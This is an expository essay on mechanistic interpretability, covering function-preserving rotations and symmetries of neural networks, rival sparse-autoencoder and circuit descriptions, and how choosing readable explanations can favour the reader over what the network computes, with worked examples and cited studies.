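# Equivalent internal descriptions of neural networks and the selection of persuasive explanations

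## One function, many internal descriptions

Mechanistic interpretability explains what neural networks do by their internal computations. Engineers decide how a network learns, but they have to study the trained network to find out what it learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace such attempts to the 1980s and earlier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers propose internal variables, derive predictions from them, and intervene on the network to test the predictions. Researchers first looked for meaning in single neurons, and later in combinations of neurons and the pathways between them. In every case they have to choose how to describe the inside of the network, and there is usually more than one way. A network small enough to work through by hand shows the difficulty.

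### An addition network, described twice

Take a network that adds two numbers. It receives x₁ and x₂, copies them into a hidden layer h = (x₁, x₂), and multiplies that layer by the output weights (1, 1), so the output is x₁ + x₂. Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees. The new hidden layer is

h′ = ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₂ − x₁)/√2)

and the output weights that go with it are (√2, 0). Multiplying out gives x₁ + x₂ again, for every possible input. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the original hidden layer holds (3, 1), the rotated one holds roughly (2.83, −1.41), and both versions return 4.

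Someone who reads the first version will report two features that contribute equally, one for each input. Someone who reads the second will report a single feature, the sum, and a direction that varies with the input but never affects the output. Intervening on the network does not settle which of them is right. Setting the second hidden unit to zero lowers the output from 4 to 3 in the first version and leaves it unchanged in the second, as each reader's account predicts.

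Any angle in between also works. A rotation of 30 degrees gives the hidden units 0.87x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 0.87x₂ − 0.5x₁, with output weights of about 1.37 and 0.37. The network still computes the same sum, but researchers would be unlikely to publish this description as an explanation.

A function-preserving reparameterization changes a network's weights or internal coordinates without changing its output for any input. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the general form for a two-layer network without nonlinearities, f(x) = W₂W₁x. If an orthonormal matrix O rotates the hidden layer and the next layer undoes the rotation, the network computes W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which is the same function. They note that a single neuron in such a network therefore "could represent any arbitrary feature". An appendix to *Is This the Subspace You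 Are Looking for?* (2023) works through an example with three hidden units, in which one of the rotated directions has no causal connection to the output.

### Coordinates, features and circuits

A layer's activations are the numbers it holds for a given input. They give a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A basis is a set of directions used as coordinates for that space. The example above used two bases for the same space.

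*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes layers where the choice of basis is arbitrary from layers with a privileged basis, meaning one that the architecture or the training singles out. Its example of the arbitrary kind is word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. If we transform the embeddings by an invertible matrix and apply the inverse to the weights that follow, the coordinates change but the model still computes the same function. When a nonlinearity is applied to a layer's units, a change of basis usually does change the function. Suppose the addition network applied a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each hidden unit. On the inputs 3 and −1, the first version would return 3 and the rotated version would return 2.

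This limits what one can do to the network. It does not limit what one can do on paper, since a researcher can record the activations of any layer and express them in whatever basis seems helpful. Nor does a privileged basis guarantee that the meaningful directions lie along it, as Elhage and colleagues themselves point out. (Which changes of coordinates a given architecture leaves free is a question about its symmetry group.)

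For most purposes, a feature is a property of the input that corresponds to a direction in activation space. The word has no settled definition, and Elhage and colleagues consider three without firmly committing to any. They also suggest that a network may store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which would explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things.

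The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular tool for separating such overlapping features. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training objective is to keep the rewritten activations close to the originals while using few features at once. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, observe that this objective does not include readability, so directions that no one could interpret would satisfy it just as well. A person or a language model names each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs where it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that the features an SAE finds are only one possible decomposition of the activations, and that as mechanisms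 they are "underdetermined".

A circuit is a subgraph of a network (a set of its components and connections) that reproduces the network's behaviour on a chosen task when the researcher removes or replaces the rest. In the standard example, the task is for a language model to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights. Two runs that differ only in their seeds generally end with different weights. This applies both to a network and to an SAE trained on its activations, so the same activations can yield two different dictionaries.

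### Legible and faithful

Legibility is how easily a person, or a model used in place of one, can put an internal description into words. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes, as measured by a stated test. The definition has to include the test because no one can directly compare an explanation with the network's reasoning. Researchers use proxies instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

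A recent method, the natural language autoencoder, shows that an explanation can be legible without being faithful. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a few fragments of English, and a second copy turns the English back into an activation. The English counts as a success if the second copy recovers the original activation. Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. The English is also a product of training rather than something discovered in the model. The objective alone would allow a code that people can't read, so the designers first train the system on readable summaries and then penalize it for drifting from that style.

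### What a readable description is evidence of

If many descriptions of a network pass the same tests, and a researcher publishes the most readable one, what has the researcher learned about the network?

In the addition example, a researcher learns very little about the network from finding a tidy description. Any network with linear layers and a single output has a rotation that puts the whole output on one hidden unit and leaves the others idle. This rotation points the first axis along the output weights. A researcher who searches the rotations for the description with the fewest working parts will therefore find a one-feature account of the addition network, but also of a network that computes 7x₁ − 2x₂ and of a network with random weights. Each account is true, but it is no evidence that the network is simpler than any other, because the search was bound to succeed. A tidy description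 would be stronger evidence if most networks did not have one. How much stronger depends on how many descriptions the search covered, and the researcher can calculate it.

Explanation multiplicity is the existence of several incompatible explanations that pass the same tests equally well. Its opposite is identifiability, where the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation for a fixed behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarizes their answer, for small networks trained on logical functions, as "overwhelming non-identifiability".

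However, there are different kinds of multiplicity, and an argument that works for one may fail for another. An exact reparameterization, such as the 45-degree rotation, provably gives the same outputs as the original on every input. Observing the network's behaviour therefore cannot favour one version over the other, and any reason to prefer one must come from elsewhere, such as the architecture.

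Equivalence is less final when two researchers decompose the same activations differently, for example with two SAE dictionaries or two circuits for the same task. The network's weights stay the same, and only the decomposition changes. The two descriptions are equivalent relative to a test. Two circuits may both reproduce the network's behaviour on one set of sentences but differ on others, so a better test might or might not eliminate one of them.

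Different networks with similar accuracy are a separate case. Statisticians call a set of models that predict about equally well, but may differ inside, a Rashomon set. If two such models receive different explanations, both explanations can be correct, each for its own model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes the redundancy of circuits within one network from this variation in weights across networks. The distinction matters because choosing a description for its readability is most problematic when there is only one network to describe. The rest of the discussion covers that problem, in the form of exact reparameterizations and of rival dictionaries and circuits, and uses Rashomon sets only for comparison.

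### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

The worry is older than SAEs. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished two strategies for producing explanations. A descriptive strategy fixes a form of explanation, such as a decision tree of limited depth, and generates the explanation of that form that is most faithful to the model. A persuasive strategy gives up some of that fidelity and often takes account of what users know or like. Herman thought persuasion could be legitimate. For example, it is reasonable to cut a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can follow it, though doing so is already persuasive.

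Herman worried about how a research field selects its methods. Users trust explanations that match their expectations, and researchers evaluate explanations by asking users. Methods that suit human habits of thought therefore score well and get published, and later researchers imitate them. Over time, the methods overfit to their audience without anyone intending it. Herman's position paper describes how this could happen but reports no experiment to test whether it does.

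Later work adopted the distinction under other names. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) cites Herman in separating an interpretation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. It gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. That may be worse than any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

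Herman's definitions do not quite cover the addition network, though. Persuasion, as Herman defines it, reduces fidelity, so in principle one could detect it by measuring the loss. The rotated and unrotated descriptions both have perfect fidelity, so both are descriptive by Herman's definition. Yet a researcher who picks the 45-degree version because it reads better has chosen between them solely by the reader's taste, and a fidelity test cannot detect this.

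More recently, Srinivas's *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* describes the problem in a form that does cover this case. Training selects a model for its outputs, but interpretability researchers study its internals, and different internals can produce the same outputs while leading to different interpretations. For example, a complicated invertible transformation can make a layer unintelligible without changing the model's function. Srinivas acknowledges the usual replies, that nonlinearities privilege a basis and that networks tend to represent concepts as directions, but regards both as accidental structure that is risky to rely on. Srinivas thinks it is better to constrain training so that the structure has to be there. "Accidental" may be too strong for the first reply, since the ReLU in the example above rules out the 45-degree rotation as a rewriting of the network.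 However, a researcher can still choose the rotated coordinates when writing up the result.

### Innocent and deliberate searches

None of this requires dishonesty. Statisticians met the same problem in analyzing experiments. American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014) contrasts a researcher who runs many tests and reports the best result with one who runs a single test, chosen after looking at the data. The second researcher would have chosen a different test if the data had been different, so the reported significance is as unreliable as if they had deliberately searched through many tests for the best result.

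Circuit research offers similar choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same tool would file the same technical documentation under the EU's AI Act. Mahale tested GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on the task about Mary and John, running 15,840 combinations of settings that had each appeared in a published implementation. A fixed rule turned circuits into statements about where in the network the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73.2% of the possible pairs of these statements disagreed. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by the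 layers they pointed to, 27.1% of pairs still conflicted. This is one small model and one task, but an analyst who tried a few of these settings in good faith and kept the clearest result could have reported either location.

An analyst can also search these alternatives deliberately for a preferred explanation. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, studied such searches in a Rashomon set, where the models differ. They had an automated tool search for accurate models on 23 datasets, without regard to explanations, and then checked whether the most important input in a baseline model was still among the top three. On about a third of the datasets, it had dropped out of the top three in almost every model more accurate than the baseline. On roughly another third, it had dropped out in none of them. Where alternatives existed, an analyst who wanted a particular explanation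 needed only to pick a model that gave it, and a search aimed at that explanation found one faster.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, show that the same thing can happen with one fixed model. In their example, a bank's model refuses a woman a loan. The bank truthfully tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more in income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she were a man, but the bank doesn't tell her this, even though it claims to prefer explanations that change fewer things. In their experiments, an imagined auditor had varying degrees of access to the procedure behind such explanations. Even with full access, the auditor often could not detect the cherry-picking, because ordinary variation between defensible settings changed the usual quality measures more than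 the cherry-picking did.

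## Mathematical results on equivalent coordinates and on choosing among them

An analyst can search among equivalent descriptions only if a network has more than one. The addition network allows any rotation of its hidden layer. Larger networks allow rotations in some layers but not others, and each standard component has an exact rule for which changes of coordinates it allows.

### Changes that preserve the function

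Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinearity. If we multiply W₁ and b₁ by an invertible matrix A, the nonlinearity receives Az where it used to receive z. The next layer can cancel this if there is an invertible matrix B with

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z,

because replacing W₂ with W₂B⁻¹ then restores the original function. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the matrices A that pass this test the intertwiner group of σ, and they work it out for several nonlinearities.

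Without a nonlinearity, any invertible matrix gives equivalent coordinates for the hidden layer. With a sigmoid, which squashes each unit's value into the range from 0 to 1, only permutations do, so we can only reorder the hidden units. With a ReLU we can also rescale each unit, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey further cases, including tanh, where flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Rescaling changes the output with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes that it preserves the output exactly for one of the two input paths of SwiGLU, the gated layer in Llama-style language models.

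Attention heads allow a wider range of equivalent coordinates. A head uses the inner product of a query vector and a key vector to compute how strongly to weight one word when updating another. Queries and keys affect the output only through this product, so an invertible linear change to the queries leaves the output unchanged if the keys undergo a compensating change. The head's value and output matrices can be changed together in the same way.

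The largest freedom is in the residual stream, the running vector that every block of a transformer reads from and adds to. In many recent models, each block first normalizes the stream with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length (up to a constant). Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so rotating before normalizing gives the same result as rotating after. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that rotating the whole stream by any orthogonal matrix Q leaves the model's output unchanged, provided that we rotate everything written to the stream and undo the rotation wherever a block reads from it.

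| Place in the network | Change | Compensating change |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units, same nonlinearity on each | W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁ (P a permutation) | W₂ → W₂P⁻¹ |
| Hidden units with ReLU | W₁ → DW₁, b₁ → Db₁ (D diagonal and positive) | W₂ → W₂D⁻¹ |
| Queries and keys of a head | W_Q → AW_Q (A invertible) | W_K → (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K |
| Values and output of a head | W_V → AW_V (A invertible) | W_O → W_OA⁻¹ |
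| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains absorbed | Embeddings, output matrices and output biases multiplied by Q (orthogonal) | W_in → W_inQᵀ for every matrix that reads the stream, including the last |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | As above, but Q must keep the all-ones direction | As above |

The condition on gains is needed because RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain, and this does not commute with rotation. Suppose the stream holds (3, 4) and the gains are 2 and 1. Normalizing to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), and applying the gains gives (1.2, 0.8). If we first rotate clockwise by 45 degrees, then normalize, apply the gains and rotate back, we get (1.3, 1.5). Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrices solves this without changing the function, and any rotation is then allowed.

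LayerNorm, the older normalization, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) proves that a rotation still leaves the network's output unchanged if it maps that direction to itself or its opposite. A rotation in D dimensions has D(D − 1)/2 free parameters, or about 8.4 million for a stream of 4,096 coordinates, and keeping one direction fixed removes only 4,095 of them. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this restriction by multiplying the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which leaves an RMSNorm network where any rotation can be used.

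Rotary position embeddings, which many models use to encode word order, do limit the changes to queries and keys. Simple rescaling survives them.

### Rotated language models

Engineers apply these rotations to real language models to help quantize them, which means storing weights and activations with fewer bits. In a common four-bit scheme, the step between neighbouring values is a seventh of the largest value. If one coordinate holds 70 and the rest hold about 1, the step is 10 and the rest all round to zero.

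Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, removed such outliers from LLaMA-2 models by rotating the residual stream with a randomized Hadamard matrix, which mixes all the old coordinates equally into each new one. At full precision, the rotated model computes the same function as the original. The four-bit version of the largest model (70 billion parameters) kept 99% of its accuracy on tasks given without examples.

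They also wanted to rotate the activations inside each feed-forward block, just after the nonlinearity. The next weight matrix can undo that rotation, but no earlier matrix can perform it, because the nonlinearity is in between. They therefore had to add a multiplication that the model carries out every time it runs.

In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B. All 100 versions compute the same function at full precision. After four-bit quantization, the best was 13 points more accurate than the worst on a set of reasoning tasks. They then optimized the rotation directly, in 100 steps on 800 text samples, and the result beat all 100 random ones.

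This is a search among equivalent descriptions for one with a desirable property, like a search for a readable basis. Anyone can check accuracy after quantization on new tasks, so there is little doubt that the search found something useful. But a search scored by readability has no such check unless the researcher adds one.

### What a nonlinearity establishes about a basis

It takes only a few lines to see why ReLU blocks rotation. Suppose ReLU(Az) = B·ReLU(z) for every z, and consider the first coordinate of each side in two dimensions:

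ReLU(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂) = b₁ReLU(z₁) + b₂ReLU(z₂)

At z = (−1, 0) the right side is zero, so a₁ can't be negative, and by the same argument neither can a₂. At z = (1, 0) we get b₁ = a₁. At z = (1, −1) the right side is still a₁, but the left side is smaller if a₁ and a₂ are both positive. So at most one of them is nonzero, and each new unit is a positive multiple of a single old unit, which leaves only permutations and rescalings.

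Godfrey and colleagues also prove a kind of converse. The matrices that ReLU allows are exactly those that map the set of positive half-axes onto itself, and the only finite sets of half-lines that all these matrices preserve lie along the axes. The symmetries alone therefore determine the neuron axes. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that this might justify interpreting single neurons, but only in layers with the right nonlinearity.

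The theorem covers which rewritings of the network are possible, but not what the neurons mean or whether training leads to one particular set of them. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts and matched up their neurons as well as they could. The correlation between matched neurons hardly rose as the networks got wider, and at most widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones.

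The proof also depends on an input like (1, −1), where one unit is on and the other is off, but the training data may contain no such input. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call ReLU units synchronized if they switch on for exactly the same training examples. On those examples the ReLU multiplies the whole group by either one or zero, so we can mix the units with any invertible matrix that has no negative entries and let the next layer undo it. The axes are then privileged in theory but not on the training data. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives two simpler examples of these accidental symmetries. The outgoing weights of a unit that never switches on can take any value, and two identical units can share their outgoing weights in any proportion. Any standard list of symmetries therefore gives only a lower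 bound on the freedom in a trained network.

Conversely, a trained network can have special axes where its architecture has none. Liu and colleagues measured the kurtosis of LLaMA-2 7B's activations, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and rises with the number of extreme values. It exceeded 200 in many layers in the model's own coordinates, but was about 3 in every layer after a random rotation. The architecture treats these coordinate systems alike, so the difference has to come from training. The optimizer may be one cause. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* shows that no standard optimizer is equivariant to transformer reparameterizations, so two versions of the same function can become different functions after further training. The kurtosis measurements are good evidence that training singled out some coordinates, but not that those coordinates mean anything to a reader.

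### What survives a change of coordinates

If we are free to rotate the coordinates, any property that changes under rotation depends partly on which coordinates we chose. A rotation Q preserves lengths and inner products, since (Qx)·(Qy) = x·y, so it also preserves everything computed from them. This includes distances, the angles between subspaces, and the singular values of a set of activations, which measure how much the activations vary along each principal direction. A subspace moves with the rotation, but the same activations still lie in it. A linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations, fitted to detect some property of the input) stays exactly as accurate if we rotate its weights too.

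Rotation does not preserve the value of a single coordinate or the number of zeros. For example, the 45-degree rotation turns (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71). The distribution of values within one coordinate also changes, as the kurtosis figures show. The claim that some direction in the stream separates French from English is therefore about the network itself, but the claim that coordinate 12 separates them depends on the basis, as do claims about sparsity.

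A larger group of coordinate changes preserves fewer properties. Arbitrary invertible linear maps can change lengths, angles and singular values, and mainly preserve rank and which subspaces contain which. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under certain nondegeneracy assumptions, two models with the same behaviour have final-layer representations that differ by an invertible linear map plus a shift. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine the angle between two concepts in that layer.

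Even rescaling, the mildest of the continuous changes, can upset a common measurement. Researchers often rank attention heads by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights, on the assumption that a larger gradient means a more important head. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, considers what happens if we multiply a head's key weights by c and divide its query weights by c. The squared gradient score becomes

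S² = ac² + b/c²

where a and b are the squared gradients of the query and key weights before the change. Suppose one head has a = b = 1 and another has a = b = 4. Their scores are 1.41 and 2.83. Setting c = 3 for the first head raises its score to 3.02 and reverses the ranking, though no output has changed. Kim proves that suitable scales can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as none of these gradients is zero. In one experiment, two versions of a sentiment classifier with identical predictions led to different choices of which 22 heads to delete. The choices differed in only four heads, but one of the resulting models was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%.

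### The interaction basis

One response is to look for a basis that comes out the same whatever coordinates one starts from. Bushnaq and colleagues propose such a basis and call it the interaction basis. They compute two matrices for each layer:

G = average of f fᵀ, and M = average of JᵀJ

Here f is the layer's activation vector, J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to f, and the averages run over a dataset. G measures how the activations vary, and M measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in f along each direction. The method first changes coordinates so that G becomes the identity matrix, dropping directions in which the activations never vary. It then rotates the coordinates to make M diagonal, rescales the axes, and drops directions that don't affect the outputs.

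The starting coordinates don't matter because the first step removes every invertible linear change except a rotation, and the second step removes the rotation. The axes can still be reflected, and if M has repeated eigenvalues, the directions that share an eigenvalue can still be rotated among themselves.

Suppose the inputs to the addition network are independent with mean zero and variance one, so that G is already the identity. The derivatives of the output are (1, 1), so M has the eigenvector (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue 2 and the eigenvector (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue 0. The method keeps the first eigenvector and drops the second, which leaves a single feature, the sum. We would get the same feature if we started from the network rotated by 30 degrees.

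So the interaction basis settles the dispute between the two readers of the addition network, but only by convention. A fixed procedure takes away the researcher's opportunity to choose, which is useful, but the one-feature description is still no evidence of simplicity, since every linear network with a single output has one. (A rule that always picked the least readable basis could be just as invariant.)

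Bushnaq and colleagues motivate the construction by assuming that activations and derivatives are roughly independent, which they call a strong assumption. The basis also can't have more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can't represent features stored in superposition. In a follow-up study, a variant of the basis gave sparse and interpretable results on toy models but was much less useful on large language models.

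### An illustration of selection

Without a fixed rule, the researcher chooses among the equivalent coordinates. The following calculation illustrates how much that choice could favour the reader over the network, using assumed rather than measured distributions and numbers.

A researcher compares N candidate descriptions of a network. Each has an informativeness I, which is how well it supports further correct predictions about the network, and an appeal A, which is how much readers like it. The researcher can't tell the two apart and keeps the candidate with the highest I + A. Suppose the candidates are independent of one another, and I and A are jointly normal with mean zero, variances σ_I² and σ_A², and covariance c.

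The sum I + A has variance σ_I² + σ_A² + 2c. The winner's sum is on average m_N standard deviations above zero, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. Of that excess, informativeness accounts on average for the fraction (σ_I² + c)/(σ_I² + σ_A² + 2c), which is the slope when one regresses I on the sum. Multiplying gives

E[I of the winner] = m_N(σ_I² + c)/√(σ_I² + σ_A² + 2c)

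The winner's expected appeal has the same formula with σ_A² in place of σ_I² in the numerator.

With 100 candidates, m_N is about 2.51. Suppose appeal varies twice as much as informativeness (σ_I = 1, σ_A = 2) and the two are unrelated (c = 0). The winner is then 1.12 units more informative than a random pick and 4.49 units more appealing. Selecting on informativeness alone would have gained 2.51 units of informativeness. It would be a mistake to treat the winner's total of 5.61 as a measure of how much it reveals about the network. Searching more candidates increases both gains in the same proportion, to about 1.45 and 5.80 with 1,000 candidates.

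If appealing descriptions tend to be less informative, the search can do worse on average than picking a description at random. With c = −1.5 (a correlation of −0.75), the selected description has an expected informativeness of −0.89. The search does worse than a random pick whenever c is below −σ_I², and searching longer then lowers the expected informativeness further. A negative correlation might be the right model for a network whose real computation is messy, since a tidy description would have to leave much of it out.

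When the candidates are equally informative, the whole gain from choosing among them is in appeal. Exact reparameterizations are equally informative if only predictions about outputs count.

Real candidates are not independent. Two nearly identical rotations are closer to one candidate than two, so counting every rotation tried would overstate N. For a directed search, counting the steps may understate N considerably. In SpinQuant, a rotation optimized for only 100 steps beat the best of 100 random ones.

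### When a readable basis is evidence

The illustration leaves out the possibility that readable bases are so rare among the equivalent bases that a search would almost never find one unless the network had the structure it appears to have.

Suppose that a search finds a readable basis in 90% of networks that have real structure, and that in a network without it, each candidate has a one in 1,000 chance of looking readable by luck. A search through 100 candidates then succeeds on an unstructured network 9.5% of the time, so success is about nine times as likely on a structured network. If the chance per candidate is one in a million, success is about 9,000 times as likely. But if the chance is one in 1,000 and the researcher tries 10,000 candidates, the search succeeds almost every time on either kind of network, and success is almost no evidence of structure. The strength of the evidence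 therefore depends on the probability that the whole search would succeed by luck, under a standard of readability set in advance.

For some kinds of sparsity we can bound that probability. Each coordinate in a new basis is a weighted sum of the old ones. In D dimensions, such a sum can be exactly zero on at most D − 1 activation vectors if the vectors are in general position, meaning that any D of them are linearly independent. So if we record a million such vectors with 4,096 coordinates each, no basis has a coordinate that is zero on more than 4,095 of them, or about 0.4%. A researcher who finds coordinates that are zero on 95% of a million inputs has found structure that searching through bases could not have produced.

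However, the structure need not be learned. A ReLU unit with random weights is typically zero on about half of its inputs, and sparse inputs can make activations sparse. The bound also fails for dictionaries with more directions than the layer has dimensions, as SAEs usually have. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one entry per input represents each input with a single feature. The bound also covers only linear changes of coordinates, and nonlinear alignment maps are far more flexible.

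Sparse connections are much weaker evidence than sparse activations, because in some networks a change of coordinates produces them even when the weights are random. In *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, Bird (2026) designs nonlinearities that act only on the length of the activation vector, so they commute with every rotation. A singular value decomposition splits any weight matrix between two such layers into a rotation, a diagonal matrix and another rotation, and the neighbouring layers can absorb both rotations. Each unit in the first layer then connects to at most one unit in the second. Doing this to alternating layers of a deep, wide network removes about half the parameters without changing the function.

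A more general argument for trusting simple descriptions is that there are too few short descriptions for most strings to have one. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length have a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. If an account of a network is much shorter than the network's weights and still reproduces them, luck is a poor explanation. But the account has to include the change of coordinates. Rotating the addition network removes one output weight and adds one angle, so the full description is no shorter. In a wide residual stream, the rotation alone has millions of parameters, and a list of features in the rotated basis may be short because those parameters hold information that the list leaves out.

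Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, also gives reason to expect trained networks to have simple structure. According to the theory, training favours solutions with many redundant parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues build on this idea. They show that when redundancy is caused by synchronized units, or by activations that fill only part of their space, the network has a representation with at least one missing interaction between units for every redundant parameter. If training does favour these kinds of redundancy, sparse descriptions exist because of what the network learned. They extend the argument to separate modules only heuristically, and acknowledge that real networks may have no good modular solutions.

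The best case for readability is that only one sparse description is possible. Mathematicians have proved that this holds under certain conditions for sparse coding, the problem that SAEs try to solve. Suppose that every activation is a combination of at most k directions from a dictionary of m, and that different combinations always give different activations. If the data include enough varied examples of each group of k directions, then any dictionary of m directions that describes all the activations equally sparsely must match the original, except for the order and scale of its entries. When k = 1, the activations lie on m lines through the origin, and any dictionary that uses one direction per activation has to contain those lines. When k = 2, the activations lie on planes, and the directions are the lines where the planes meet.

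These theorems would justify treating a learned dictionary as a discovery, but their conditions are demanding. A dictionary of 1,000 directions with ten active at a time has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten, so no dataset covers them all, although some versions of the theorem need far fewer. The basic theorem also assumes that combinations of directions reproduce the activations exactly, while an SAE's combinations do so only approximately. Finally, the uniqueness result applies only to the best solution, which training may not reach. If two training runs on the same activations give different dictionaries, either at least one run has not found the unique solution or there isn't one.

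## Experiments that rotate a network without changing its output

A rotation that preserves a network's output can still change how easy its units are to interpret. Researchers first measured this effect in image classifiers, where a program can check whether a unit responds to something people have a word for.

### Concept detectors in AlexNet

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled images in which people had labelled the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, wheels or the colour red. For every unit in a layer, they found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations, and marked the regions above that level. They scored the overlap between these regions and each concept's labelled regions by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both divided by the number in either. A unit counts as a detector for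 its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and a layer's legibility is the number of different concepts its units detect.

The threshold is lenient. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 80 pixels is enough (80/1,920 ≈ 0.042). Still, in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by other people.

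Bau and colleagues used a version of AlexNet trained to recognize places, in which that layer has 256 units. They drew a random rotation Q of the 256-dimensional space and scored the rotated coordinates as if they were units. Undoing the rotation before the next layer leaves every classification unchanged, but the rotated layer had 80% fewer detected concepts. They also rotated the layer gradually, using fractional powers of Q, and the number of detected concepts fell as the rotation grew. Earlier researchers had reported "no distinction" between single units and random combinations of them. If that were right, rotating the layer might have changed which concepts were detected, but the total would have stayed about the same.

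This result shows that legibility depends on the basis, and so is not a property of the function that the network computes. It also shows that the trained basis is more legible than a random one, and so that training put legible structure in that basis. The second finding is stronger evidence than most claims of legibility, because the unit axes were fixed before anyone scored them. Selection therefore can't explain the difference in legibility.

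However, this comparison uses only random rotations, which blend all 256 units into each coordinate. A deliberate search might find axes that are easier to interpret than the units. The count also leaves out unlabelled concepts.

### Rotation with and without an activation function

If the nonlinearity makes the unit axes special, the gap should disappear in a layer without one. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the experiment on three image classifiers. The first was a standard ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each residual block. The second was a ResNet-50 that they trained without that ReLU, and the third was a ConvNeXt, a newer design that has no nonlinearity there. With rotation, the share of legible units fell in the standard ResNet-50, as in AlexNet, but stayed level in the modified one and rose in the ConvNeXt.

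This supports the idea that the activation function ties legibility to the units. But the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer legible units in any basis, so the modified ResNet had few that a rotation could remove. Removing the ReLU mostly made the network less legible, rather than making it legible in every direction.

In another experiment, Godfrey and colleagues changed the weights just before a ReLU in a small classifier, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The later layers recovered much more of the original accuracy after a permutation and rescaling, which they can undo exactly, than after a random rotation, which they can't.

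The residual stream of a language model is different, since no activation function acts on its coordinates. If nothing else singles out the axes, models trained from different seeds should end up with unrelated ones. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tests this on five tiny transformers trained on nested brackets. When carried over from one seed to another, reconstructions of the activations did worse than always guessing the average (explained variance between −1.53 and −0.58). After a fitted rotation, they explained 96.5% to 98.7% of the variance.

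The paper concludes that these rotations look like uniformly random ones, based partly on their distances from the identity matrix. These were between 10.80 and 11.25, close to the 11.31 expected for a uniformly random rotation in 64 dimensions. But a random permutation would also be about 11.2 from the identity, so the distance can't distinguish a rotation that mixes all the coordinates from one that only reorders them. In either case, there is no reason to expect coordinate 12 of one model to correspond to coordinate 12 of another.

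### A measurement that changes with the coordinates

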